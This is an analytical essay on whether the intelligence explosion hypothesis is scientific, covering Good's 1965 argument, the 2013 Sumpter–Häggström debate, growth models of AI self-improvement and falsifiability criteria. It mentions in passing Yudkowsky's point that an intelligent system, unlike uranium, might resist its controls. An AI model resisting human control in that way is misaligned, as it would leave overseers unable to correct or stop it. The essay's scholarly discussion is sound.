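# Whether the intelligence explosion is a scientific hypothesis, and how much evidence research funding should require

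## The hypothesis and the dispute over it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, and advances that now take years would take months or less. The idea is about as old as AI research and is still disputed. Some people believe that the future of humanity may depend on it, while others doubt that it is a subject for science at all. In October 2013 two mathematicians debated the matter on a blog, and their exchange soon centered on how to decide which hypotheses deserve limited research money.

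### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the classic statement of the hypothesis. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later worked with him on early computers. His argument has four steps and fits in one paragraph.

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
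2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

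The argument assumes a machine that far surpasses people and does not show that anyone can build one. Good had only a rough answer to whether it could be done. A critic, B. V. Bowden, had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, because the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the cost, but he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would then buy an ultraintelligent one.

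He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the four steps don't justify that certainty because they don't establish how fast machines would improve. A machine may be able to design a better one, but the improvement may be small or slow, and the next may be harder to find.

Good did give dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 text. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. They do not test the conditional claim, because no machine has yet met his definition.

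Good defended his speculation by arguing that the early stages of any endeavour require the highest share of it. He also estimated the machine's value. Another author had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good valued the machine at a million times that, but warned that its value could instead be negative. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated value to build it.

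### The feedback loop

AI researchers work in rounds. They think of a change to a learning program, write the code, run it on a large bank of computers to produce a new system, and measure how well that system performs. They keep the change if it helped, and begin again. As long as people do all the thinking and coding, the pace depends on how many of them there are and how fast they work. Once an AI system does part of the job, a better system shortens the next round, which yields a still better system. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round.

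Feedback loops do not always explode. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained why using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round is called k. If k is one half, 100 neutrons lead to 50, then 25, and the running total never passes 200. If k is 1.5, they lead to 150, then 225, and the growth continues until an outside limit stops it.

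In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, come out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depends as much on the delay in each round as on the size of k.

Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as an argument by analogy. Uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, and an intelligent system might do something of the sort. He used k as a metaphor for the return on improving a mind with the help of that same mind, and set out three views of it:

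- k below 1. Each further gain costs far more work than the last, and the easy discoveries go first. Millions of artificial geniuses then achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before.
- k slightly above 1. The world economy, full of clever people who reinvest what they earn, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI joins that economy and raises its growth rate gradually.
- k far above 1. People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. An AI could rewrite its own software at once, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

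Good's premises are compatible with all three. Yudkowsky argued for the third, but he posed the choice between them as an open problem.

### Sumpter's charge of nonsense

On 22 October 2013, David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, rejected the whole discussion in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013). He wrote it as a guest post on a colleague's blog, after readers had complained that the colleague gave such scenarios too much credit. Sumpter had read one popular book on the subject and browsed a few academic articles. He enjoyed them and found no errors of logic, but objected that they were "not related to any sense data". He called a claim nonsense if the available observations did not support it, even if it later turned out to be true.

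Sumpter illustrates his point with a person in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who has just seen a wheeled chariot for the first time. The person imagines that some magical power might one day replace the horses, that tracks might cover the planet, and that chariots might fly to the next town and drop bombs, one of them strong enough to wipe out a city. The neighbours answer that this is nonsense and that there is a harvest to bring in. The person then wonders whether a chariot could carry crops, and advances science by building a four-wheeled waggon. Sumpter grants that the vision of bombers was roughly correct, but he thinks the neighbours were right because one passing chariot was no reason to believe it.

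The neighbours, he says, are using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability after an observation. The probability that someone gives a hypothesis beforehand is its prior probability. For a hypothesis M and data D the theorem reads:

P(M given D) = P(D given M) × P(M) ÷ P(D)

Here P(M) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, P(D given M) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data.

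Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose a Mesopotamian gives a 10 percent chance to four-wheeled waggons within a few years, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to flying bombers some day. A chariot is 90 percent likely to appear this year if the waggons are coming and 10 percent likely if they are not, so the overall chance of a chariot is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. After a chariot appears, the probability of waggons rises from 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.18, or 50 percent. Bombers are thousands of years away, so the chance of a chariot this year hardly depends on them. Suppose it is 20 percent in a world that will one day have bombers. The probability of bombers then rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 0.0001 × 0.2 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.1 in 10,000.

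Sumpter made the same point more technically, using the Bayes factor, which compares how strongly two models predicted the data, averaged over everything each model leaves open. A story about bombers leaves nearly everything open, so its Bayes factor against the waggon is very low, and only an "unacceptable prior" could make up for that.

The invented figures also show a weakness in this argument, because most of the gap between the two hypotheses comes from the priors. The waggon ends up about 4,500 times as probable as the bombers, but it was already 1,000 times as probable before any chariot appeared, and the chariot raised that ratio by a factor of only 4.5. Data that have almost no bearing on a hypothesis are not evidence against it either. They leave people with their prior beliefs, which may differ.

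Good was an early Bayesian who held that a rational person takes both the prior and the weight of the evidence into account in every practical inference. According to Gizmodo, he gave a small positive probability even to the existence of God, because no data could ever change a disbelief held with 100 percent certainty.

Sumpter then listed some present-day projects that he thought more probable than an intelligence explosion: a person-sized robot that walks for two minutes without falling over in a small gust of wind, a telephone that obeys more complicated requests, and climate forecasts with a reasonable margin of error. He wrote that society should invest in testing these, and that scientists were already testing them by repeatedly making a model, predicting something from it, comparing the prediction with data, and revising the model. He did not object to people discussing improbable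 models for fun, as they might watch *The Matrix* or visit a Tarot reader, so long as nobody confused that with serious science.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, who owns the blog, answered the next day in *No nonsense* (2013). He split the case into two claims: that the possibility of an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic, and that such an explosion is very unlikely. Neither claim implies the other. Häggström called himself agnostic about the likelihood and set out only to show that the argument failed.

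He accepted the loop of models and data as a fair test for telling science from non-science, but denied that the subject must fail it. He wrote that thinking about an intelligence explosion draws on data, including the long exponential growth of computer hardware known as Moore's law, the emergence of intelligent life in nature at least once, and research on the biases of human reasoning. He added that a hypothesis nobody can test directly may still follow deductively from testable claims, as climate projections for the distant future do.

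Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*, later criticized his first example, Moore's law. It claims that the book contradicts itself, because Häggström describes Moore's law as no more than curve-fitting on one page and presents it some fifty pages later as his first piece of empirical evidence that the subject is scientific. The two passages are consistent, since a fitted curve is still data, even if it is a poor basis for a long extrapolation. The review's stronger point is that chip companies used Moore's law as a business target, so the curve partly reflects their own plans.

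On the second claim, Häggström read the robot passage as an argument that an intelligence explosion is many times harder to bring about than a robot that stays upright in the wind, therefore many times less probable, and therefore very improbable. He replied that success at a much harder task can be only slightly less probable, and gave the Gothenburg half marathon as an example. He had entered it 16 times and finished every time. Running 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, yet he put his chance of finishing the next race at about 0.97 and his chance of getting through the first 500 metres at about 0.995.

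Häggström's counterexample shows that a ranking by difficulty does not determine how far apart the probabilities are. It does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely, and he did not claim otherwise. He called estimating that probability a deep and difficult problem, and thought a key part of it was whether Yudkowsky's k is below 1 or far above it.

A reader named Anders thought the marathon a weak example, since the full race only repeats the first 500 metres many times, and he preferred the example of rockets. In 1919 the best rocket engineer alive had trouble making his rockets fly straight for ten metres. Someone could have concluded then that a trip to the moon was extremely improbable, but people went fifty years later. Technology accumulates step by step, and Anders could not see how anyone in 1919 could have judged the odds either way.

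### What each side conceded

The argument continued in the comments for the rest of the week, and both men modified their positions. Sumpter denied that he had called an intelligence explosion very unlikely. He had written that he did not know whether the idea was true. By a "model" he had meant an understanding of a process that allows someone to attach a probability to a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. He said he had such a model for runners, which had worked for Häggström and many people like him and gave sensible predictions for both 500 metres and a marathon. He also had one for walking robots, based on the design and performance of earlier robots, but it could not predict whether a robot would ever be fully autonomous.

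He has no model of an intelligence explosion and does not know what to base one on. He could start from bio-engineering, Moore's law, or the programs that learned to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each starting point leads to a model with many quantities that nobody can estimate, and only some of these models predict an explosion.

This is a better argument than the one about Mesopotamia. Häggström's 0.97 rests on a record of completed races, and there is no such record for machines that improve machines. But the argument supports a different conclusion, because a person without a working model can say only that the probability is unknown, not that it is low. Häggström accepted that he had misread his guest here, but he did not accept the guest's pessimism. He found it immodest to suppose that a topic has no promising research ideas because one mathematician cannot think of any.

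Sumpter at first said that the two of them agreed on whether the subject is science. He wrote that hypotheses lie on a spectrum of empirical support. Climate science has strong support, the intelligence explosion has much less, and prophecies that the world will end on a given date have less still. He called whatever falls below a threshold "nonsense", but the spectrum does not determine where that threshold should be. Anyone who has to divide a limited sum among hypotheses must choose one. Sumpter also mentioned an upper threshold, above which the outcome of a test is so predictable that the test is not worth funding.

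Häggström welcomed this as a retreat, and asked that a future funder remember how little the subject received compared with climate research. But in his next comment Sumpter wrote that the intelligence explosion was still nonsense and "(at present) unscientific". He also remarked that funders too often set their threshold close to what others have already done. By writing "at present", he left open the possibility that new data could change his verdict.

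Häggström also conceded that the burden of producing data lay with him, and that research on the topic was very poor compared with the established sciences. He distinguished data that inform a theory of the intelligence explosion from data that conclusively demonstrate its possibility and likelihood, and said he knew of none of the second kind. He pointed to two sources for the first kind, Yudkowsky's paper and a 2008 online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly.

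Sumpter replied that he had only ever asked for the first kind, and that the texts had too little of it. As a rough test, he proposed comparing the balance between careful discussion of data and theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* with the balance in an article on the intelligence explosion. Brain scans, genetics, studies of behaviour and learning algorithms all offered material, and in his view the science lay in the many small unanswered questions in those areas.

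By Friday afternoon Häggström and Sumpter had agreed to disagree. Häggström suggested that they differed over the right balance of deduction and observation in science, and that he was willing to stretch that balance for such an important question. Another reader, AlphaCeph, said that people like Häggström wanted permission to break a scientific norm against grand theorising. Häggström's first impulse was to say that they needed nobody's permission, but he then admitted that they did, because people who shared Sumpter's view had much influence over research funding and he was working on the subject in his spare time.

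### Three separate questions

Häggström had already distinguished whether the hypothesis is scientific from whether it is probable, and the discussion of funding added the question of whether studying it is worth the money. Whether it is scientific depends on whether anyone can use observation and reasoning to assess it, while its probability depends on the evidence so far. Whether studying it is worth the money depends on what a study would cost, what people could learn from it, and what else the money could buy.

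Deciding whether the intelligence explosion is a scientific hypothesis does not settle how much evidence research funding should require, because a forecast's testability does not determine whether it comes true. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 was testable, but it was wrong. The Mesopotamian's prediction of bombers came true even though it failed Sumpter's test.

Even together, a hypothesis's testability and probability do not settle whether research on it should be funded. The hypothesis that Häggström would finish his next half marathon was testable and had a probability of 0.97, but no research council would have paid to investigate it. A low probability does not rule out spending either. Towns build sea walls against floods they expect once in two hundred years. Councils also fund pure mathematics and moral philosophy, neither of which uses Sumpter's loop of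 predictions and data.

Answering the third question does not settle the others either. Häggström's plea that the future of humanity might be at stake is a reason to look into the matter, but high stakes do not make an intelligence explosion more probable or supply the data that Sumpter found missing.

Häggström noted in a footnote that the answers constrain one another in one respect. If the likelihood of an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic, then the statement that one is very unlikely is not a scientific statement. A reviewer who rejects a proposal because the topic is unscientific therefore cannot also claim the authority of science for saying that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely.

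## Stating the hypothesis so that it can turn out false

Sumpter and Häggström argued for most of a week without agreeing on what would count as an intelligence explosion. Other writers have proposed different definitions. An observation that refutes one version of the hypothesis may not refute another, so a research council has to know which version a study would test.

### Versions of the claim

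In his reply to Sumpter, Häggström gave the example of the hypothesis that an explosion is "likely to happen around 2100". He agreed that nobody could test it directly in 2013. If no explosion has happened by 2120, that will count against the hypothesis but not refute it, because even an event with a probability of 70 percent fails to happen three times in ten.

Häggström (2017) later contrasted two hypotheses. The first is that human technology cannot reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, by 2100 except by extreme luck. The second is that it can do so if progress continues unhampered. He admitted that the wording was somewhat vague. Neither hypothesis contains the word "likely", but the condition that progress continues unhampered creates another loophole. If governments restrict AI research in 2050 and there is no superintelligence in 2100, nobody will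 know which hypothesis was right. The second hypothesis also doesn't specify how fast AI must improve, so slow, steady progress could satisfy it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against a far more demanding version. In this version, AI systems will improve their own general intelligence, this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and the growth will continue until it causes a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad notes that most advocates expect a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, imagines a machine at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse.

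Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

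If AI systems improved themselves to twice the human level and then levelled off, Thorstad's version of the hypothesis would be false, although the world would have changed enormously. It would be hard to tell when they had reached twice the human level, or a thousand times that level, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Thorstad accepts the concept of intelligence for the sake of argument and questions the claims about its growth.

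Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Their definition includes no date and no multiple of human intelligence. The hypothesis would turn out false if AI systems took over practically all AI research and progress then continued for years at about its present speed. The authors acknowledge in a note that the definition is tricky to measure precisely, and they leave that to future work.

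*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that other authors often conflate. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up, without growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

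If a company froze its staff and hardware and its rate of progress then fell, that would refute self-sustaining acceleration. No company is likely to agree to this, so researchers have to use data from years when both were growing to estimate what would have happened. Nobody could observe infinite capability, but any firm upper limit on capability would refute the claim that it becomes infinite.

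### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Before most of these definitions existed, Yudkowsky had tried to identify the quantity the outcome depends on. His k, the factor he borrowed from the nuclear pile, stands for what he called the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to develop faster hardware or better algorithms. The gains die away if k is below 1 and explode if it is far above 1.

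His argument for k below 1 is that in many computer science problems, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power. An AI that spends a million units of work on itself might gain only about 20, the logarithm of a million to base 2. If it adds those 20 units to the million and tries again, the gain is still about 20.

Yudkowsky wanted each camp to write down its curve of returns and say which possible curves past observations had already ruled out. His example was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long. He called this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and it concerns natural selection rather than engineers, but it shows how a past observation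 can count against one value of k. He doubted that anyone could work out when an explosion would occur, so his version of the hypothesis does not predict a date.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a similar quantity into parts that researchers might measure. He calls it a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. Suppose that a small improvement in an AI's research ability could raise later research productivity by 3 percent, that half of this gain survives testing, training and deployment, and that the same improvement makes further progress 1 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 1, or 1.5, which exceeds 1, so small gains grow from one generation of systems to the next.

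On this account, the speed of progress, such as how steeply test scores rise, neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis of a self-amplifying loop. A company that doubles its staff and its computers can advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1. With a number just above 1, the compounding may at first be too slow to notice. The delay in the loop also limits how fast gains can compound. In Burtsev's model, a small gain can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much effort people add.

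### The Jones model

Most recent work puts the question in terms of a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI, it tracks software efficiency, written A, which rises as a system needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give an example: better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. The model reads:

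growth of A per month = A^(1−β) × (research input)^λ

The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the progress, and if it is lower they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find as A rises. Both sides can be divided by A to give the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = (research input)^λ ÷ A^β

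To keep this rate steady, research input^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β. If research input doubles, A can therefore rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

As long as people do the research, the research input grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many AI researchers whenever software becomes twice as efficient. The research input is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows because each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the problems getting harder.

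Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by a more general route. A 1 percent rise in A has to raise the pace of new improvements by more than 1 percent, counting every way better software helps produce more of it. They add that the exponents may change, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year may not do so later.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 1.4, then λ is 1.4 and λ − β is 0.4. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, then λ − β is −0.3, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

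| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.1 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd | 6.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| 5th | 4.0 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| 10th | 1.0 month | 12 months | 78 months |
| First ten together | 46.5 months | 120 months | 363 months |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. That takes less than four years at r = 1.4 and about thirty at r = 0.7. At r = 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing down. At r = 1.4, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.758), or about 50 months. The first ten doublings take 46.5 months, and infinitely many more would have to fit into the remaining three.

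The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. The example needs a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 93 months. A forecast that gives only r therefore leaves out information needed to check it.

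The step from A to the number of researchers is also less secure than it looks in the algebra. Chan and colleagues point out that it holds directly if A measures how efficiently a finished system runs. If A instead measures how efficiently a company can train a system, a rise in A brings more capable researchers rather than more of them, and the assumption that greater capability helps in the same proportion is questionable.

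Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a related objection. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, notes that a model of efficiency contains no intelligence at all, and he thinks "labour explosion" would be the more precise name. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. (His own r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that also has its threshold at 1.)

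### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

Taken literally, the example gives infinite software efficiency in month 50, which is impossible. If training some system takes 10^27 arithmetic operations today, its training efficiency can double at most 90 times, because training takes at least one operation. Other limits would take effect much earlier. Chan and colleagues mention that people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can operate only so fast. They conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, and they warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

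Few defenders of the hypothesis have claimed that growth would continue without limit. When a commenter in 2013 objected to "limitless run-away exponential escalation", Häggström answered that all serious thinkers in the area accept physical limits and expect the growth to flatten out. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth would become infinite. He defends hyperbolic curves as a description of part of the growth, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of an animal population that later runs out of food.

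Thorstad's example of world population shows that a hyperbola can fit decades of data and still be useless for predicting where growth ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. A famous 1960 model extended the hyperbola and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

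The number of doublings available before the limits take hold therefore matters as much as r does. If β is 1 and r is only 1.02, progress accelerates and sustains itself, but A would have to double 166 times before the pace was ten times today's. By the count above, at most 90 doublings are available. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore occur without an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

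### The time for one round

The equations above also treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately contributed to the next, but AI research proceeds in rounds. Ord calls the length of one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that this is the main factor in whether growth tends towards a vertical asymptote, meaning infinity at a finite date.

He proves that such growth requires two things. The gains from successive rounds must add up without limit, and the durations of the infinitely many rounds must add up to a finite time. The time per round must therefore approach zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds are over within two years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total duration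 has no limit, so the asymptote never comes.

If rounds have a minimum length, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. For example, if every round takes at least a week, at most 52 can finish in a year, and each adds a finite amount.

In the worked example, the sixth doubling at r = 1.4 takes three months. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can now take three months or more. After that point, the curve could continue only if companies trained systems faster, improved them without retraining from scratch, or got several doublings from one training run.

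Ord finds it very unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while machines took over from people, settle into exponential growth at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

This counts heavily against the strict definition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, but much less against the looser ones. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year, with many of the same dangers. A year of ordinary progress would then take about five weeks, which fits the main wording of Chan and colleagues' definition. But they also say that the software-driven explosion they have in mind requires self-sustaining acceleration, and a one-off speed-up need not sustain itself, so their definition does not settle whether Ord's case counts.

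Ord also argues that measurements over a finite stretch of a curve can neither confirm nor exclude an asymptote unless someone assumes the shape of the rest, because whether the curve reaches infinity depends on its whole course. An r above 1 this year is therefore only limited evidence for an asymptote. A claim that progress will be ten times faster within a stated period does not have this problem, because people can check it when the period ends.

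### The charge of retreat

Because the hypothesis has so many versions, a defender can switch between them mid-argument. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, Thorstad accused defenders of doing this. He said that until very recently everyone agreed on the three-part definition, which he traces to the editors' introduction of a 2012 anthology. When he argues against that version, some people reply that they never predicted accelerating growth, or machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and now defend what they call a "weak singularity hypothesis". He doesn't object to people making the weaker claim, but considers it a different claim that needs its own discussion.

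The history only partly supports him. Yudkowsky had separated the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up by 2013, and Häggström rejected the literal infinity the same year, so not all of the weaker claims are recent. Chan and colleagues also do not fit the description well. They drop the orders of magnitude but keep the acceleration, and they state openly what they mean.

Still, Thorstad has identified a real way to cheat, which is to collect evidence that AI helps programmers, present it as support for "the intelligence explosion", and then justify a grant by the dangers of a machine as far above people as people are above mice. Critics can make the opposite mistake by showing that capability cannot become infinite and then dismissing a tenfold speed-up as well. Thorstad avoids that mistake by setting aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.

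### What a fixed statement has to contain

Neither side can switch versions if the claim is in writing before the data come in. A usable statement needs at least the following:

- A measure, including its scale. Ord notes that progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating of players, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even go to infinity harmlessly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.
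- A range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve rapidly at narrow research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work.
- A starting pace, a factor by which progress must exceed it, and a minimum duration. Without a duration, one lucky month would count.
- A rule for separating the contribution of AI from that of additional staff and hardware.
- A boundary. Burtsev shows that exchanges between companies can make a whole industry's research self-amplifying even when no single company's is.
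- A starting condition and a deadline, so that the claim cannot stay untested for decades as Good's has.

One falsifiable version of the hypothesis might be that, within three years after a leading AI company first hands 95 percent of its research work to AI systems, there will be a six-month period in which the computing needed to reach a fixed, broad set of test scores falls by as large a factor as it did in the five years before the handover. During those six months, the company's staff would not grow and its hardware would grow by no more than half.

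The figures are arbitrary, and someone who expects a slower or larger explosion would choose others. If no company reaches 95 percent, the statement remains untested, so it also needs a date after which its author stops claiming support from it. A company that bought hardware faster than the rule allows would make the test invalid. But if the handover takes place, the conditions hold, and three years pass without such a half-year, the statement is false. Its author may then propose a weaker one, but that would be a new hypothesis and would need its own evidence.

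## Deciding whether the hypothesis is scientific

A statement that specifies a measure, a condition and a deadline can turn out false, and many people would call it scientific for that reason alone. Philosophers call the task of telling science from non-science the demarcation problem. They disagree about whether the possibility of being false is enough, and a hypothesis may pass one proposed test and fail another.

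In 2010, Eden, Moor and colleagues invited computer scientists, philosophers, economists and others to write essays for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume on whether the technological singularity is an open problem in science. "Singularity" is the wider term for an intelligence explosion and similar upheavals, and critics had dismissed the idea as pseudo-science or disguised religion. The editors wrote that before scientists could take up any version of it, someone had to turn it into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They sent contributors fifteen questions. One was what the conjecture's empirical content is and how anyone could refute or corroborate it, and another was which conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

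The editors found that existing accounts disagreed about causes and timescale, and even about whether machines or enhanced humans would become superintelligent. They wrote that this cast doubt on whether the notion was coherent.

In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) later tried to separate scientific singularity hypotheses from "pulp" ones, in which hostile robots hunt people as in *The Terminator*. He complained, with some justification, that critics often attack the film instead of the hypothesis. But he distinguished the two by their content, with serious authors worrying about indifferent machines rather than malevolent ones. This difference makes the serious authors' scenarios more plausible but no easier to test.

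### Popper's falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" qualifies, because one black swan would refute it. "At least one non-white swan exists" does not, because there may always be one that nobody has found yet. "There will be an intelligence explosion some day" has the same form as the claim about the non-white swan, because however many years pass without an explosion, one could still happen later. Popper classed such statements as metaphysics but did not think them worthless. He pointed out that atomism began as untestable speculation.

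The intelligence explosion hypothesis meets Popper's standard for a scientific claim if it includes a deadline. Popper required only that a refuting observation be possible, not that anyone be able to make it today. A claim about what happens within three years of a company handing its research over to AI therefore qualifies, even though no company has done so yet.

Open-ended exceptions can undo this. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers lecture in New York and attacked his argument on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009). Chalmers had argued that there would soon be AI, then soon a better kind called AI+, and then soon a far better kind called AI++, with each step holding only "absent defeaters". According to Pigliucci, Chalmers said that a defeater could be pretty much anything that people or nature might put in the way. Pigliucci replied that the argument then amounts to saying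 that something is true unless something proves it false. He was right about that clause, because with it no failure could count against the prediction. A defender can repair it by listing the exceptions in advance, such as a world war or a legal ban on AI research, and accepting any other failure as a refutation.

People also misuse Popper's asymmetry to decide what to believe before the evidence is in, which Häggström calls "vulgopopperianism". His example is a 2016 seminar by two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. By his account, they treated an attainable design for superintelligence like a non-white swan, so that until someone builds one, everyone may assume that nobody can do so by 2100. He says they dismissed all evidence to the contrary as "mere logical possibility".

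Häggström replied that someone who dislikes their view could demand that they prove superintelligence is out of reach, for example with a theorem that only a brute-force search could find the design. Until they did, everyone would have to assume that superintelligence is attainable. He considered both demands equally arbitrary. Dubhashi compared the worry about superintelligence with the fear that a black hole from the particle collider at CERN would destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this was unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

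Dubhashi then asked whether he had to compute a probability for every crazy scenario before he could call other things more pressing. That is a fair question about priorities, and knowing whether a hypothesis is falsifiable doesn't answer it.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, observed that scientists rarely drop a theory after one failed prediction. He therefore judged whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme protect its central claim, or hard core, and adjust the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846,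 close to the predicted position.

The hard core of the intelligence explosion programme is that better AI speeds up AI research enough to make progress accelerate. Its adjustable assumptions include the date and the mechanism. Predictions of the date have a poor record, and the dates Good gave all passed without an ultraintelligent machine. A century ago, the historian Henry Adams used a formula for the phases of history to argue that a singularity would arrive by about 2025, which has also passed. Eden and colleagues note that his date is close to modern forecasts, but agreement between forecasts does not corroborate any of them.

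Changing the mechanism was more productive. Early writers imagined one machine redesigning itself, while Chan and colleagues describe a large workforce of AI researchers inside a company. The newer account led to a quantity that people can estimate from data, the returns to research, r. It also implies that AI systems should take over a growing share of AI research before any explosion, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

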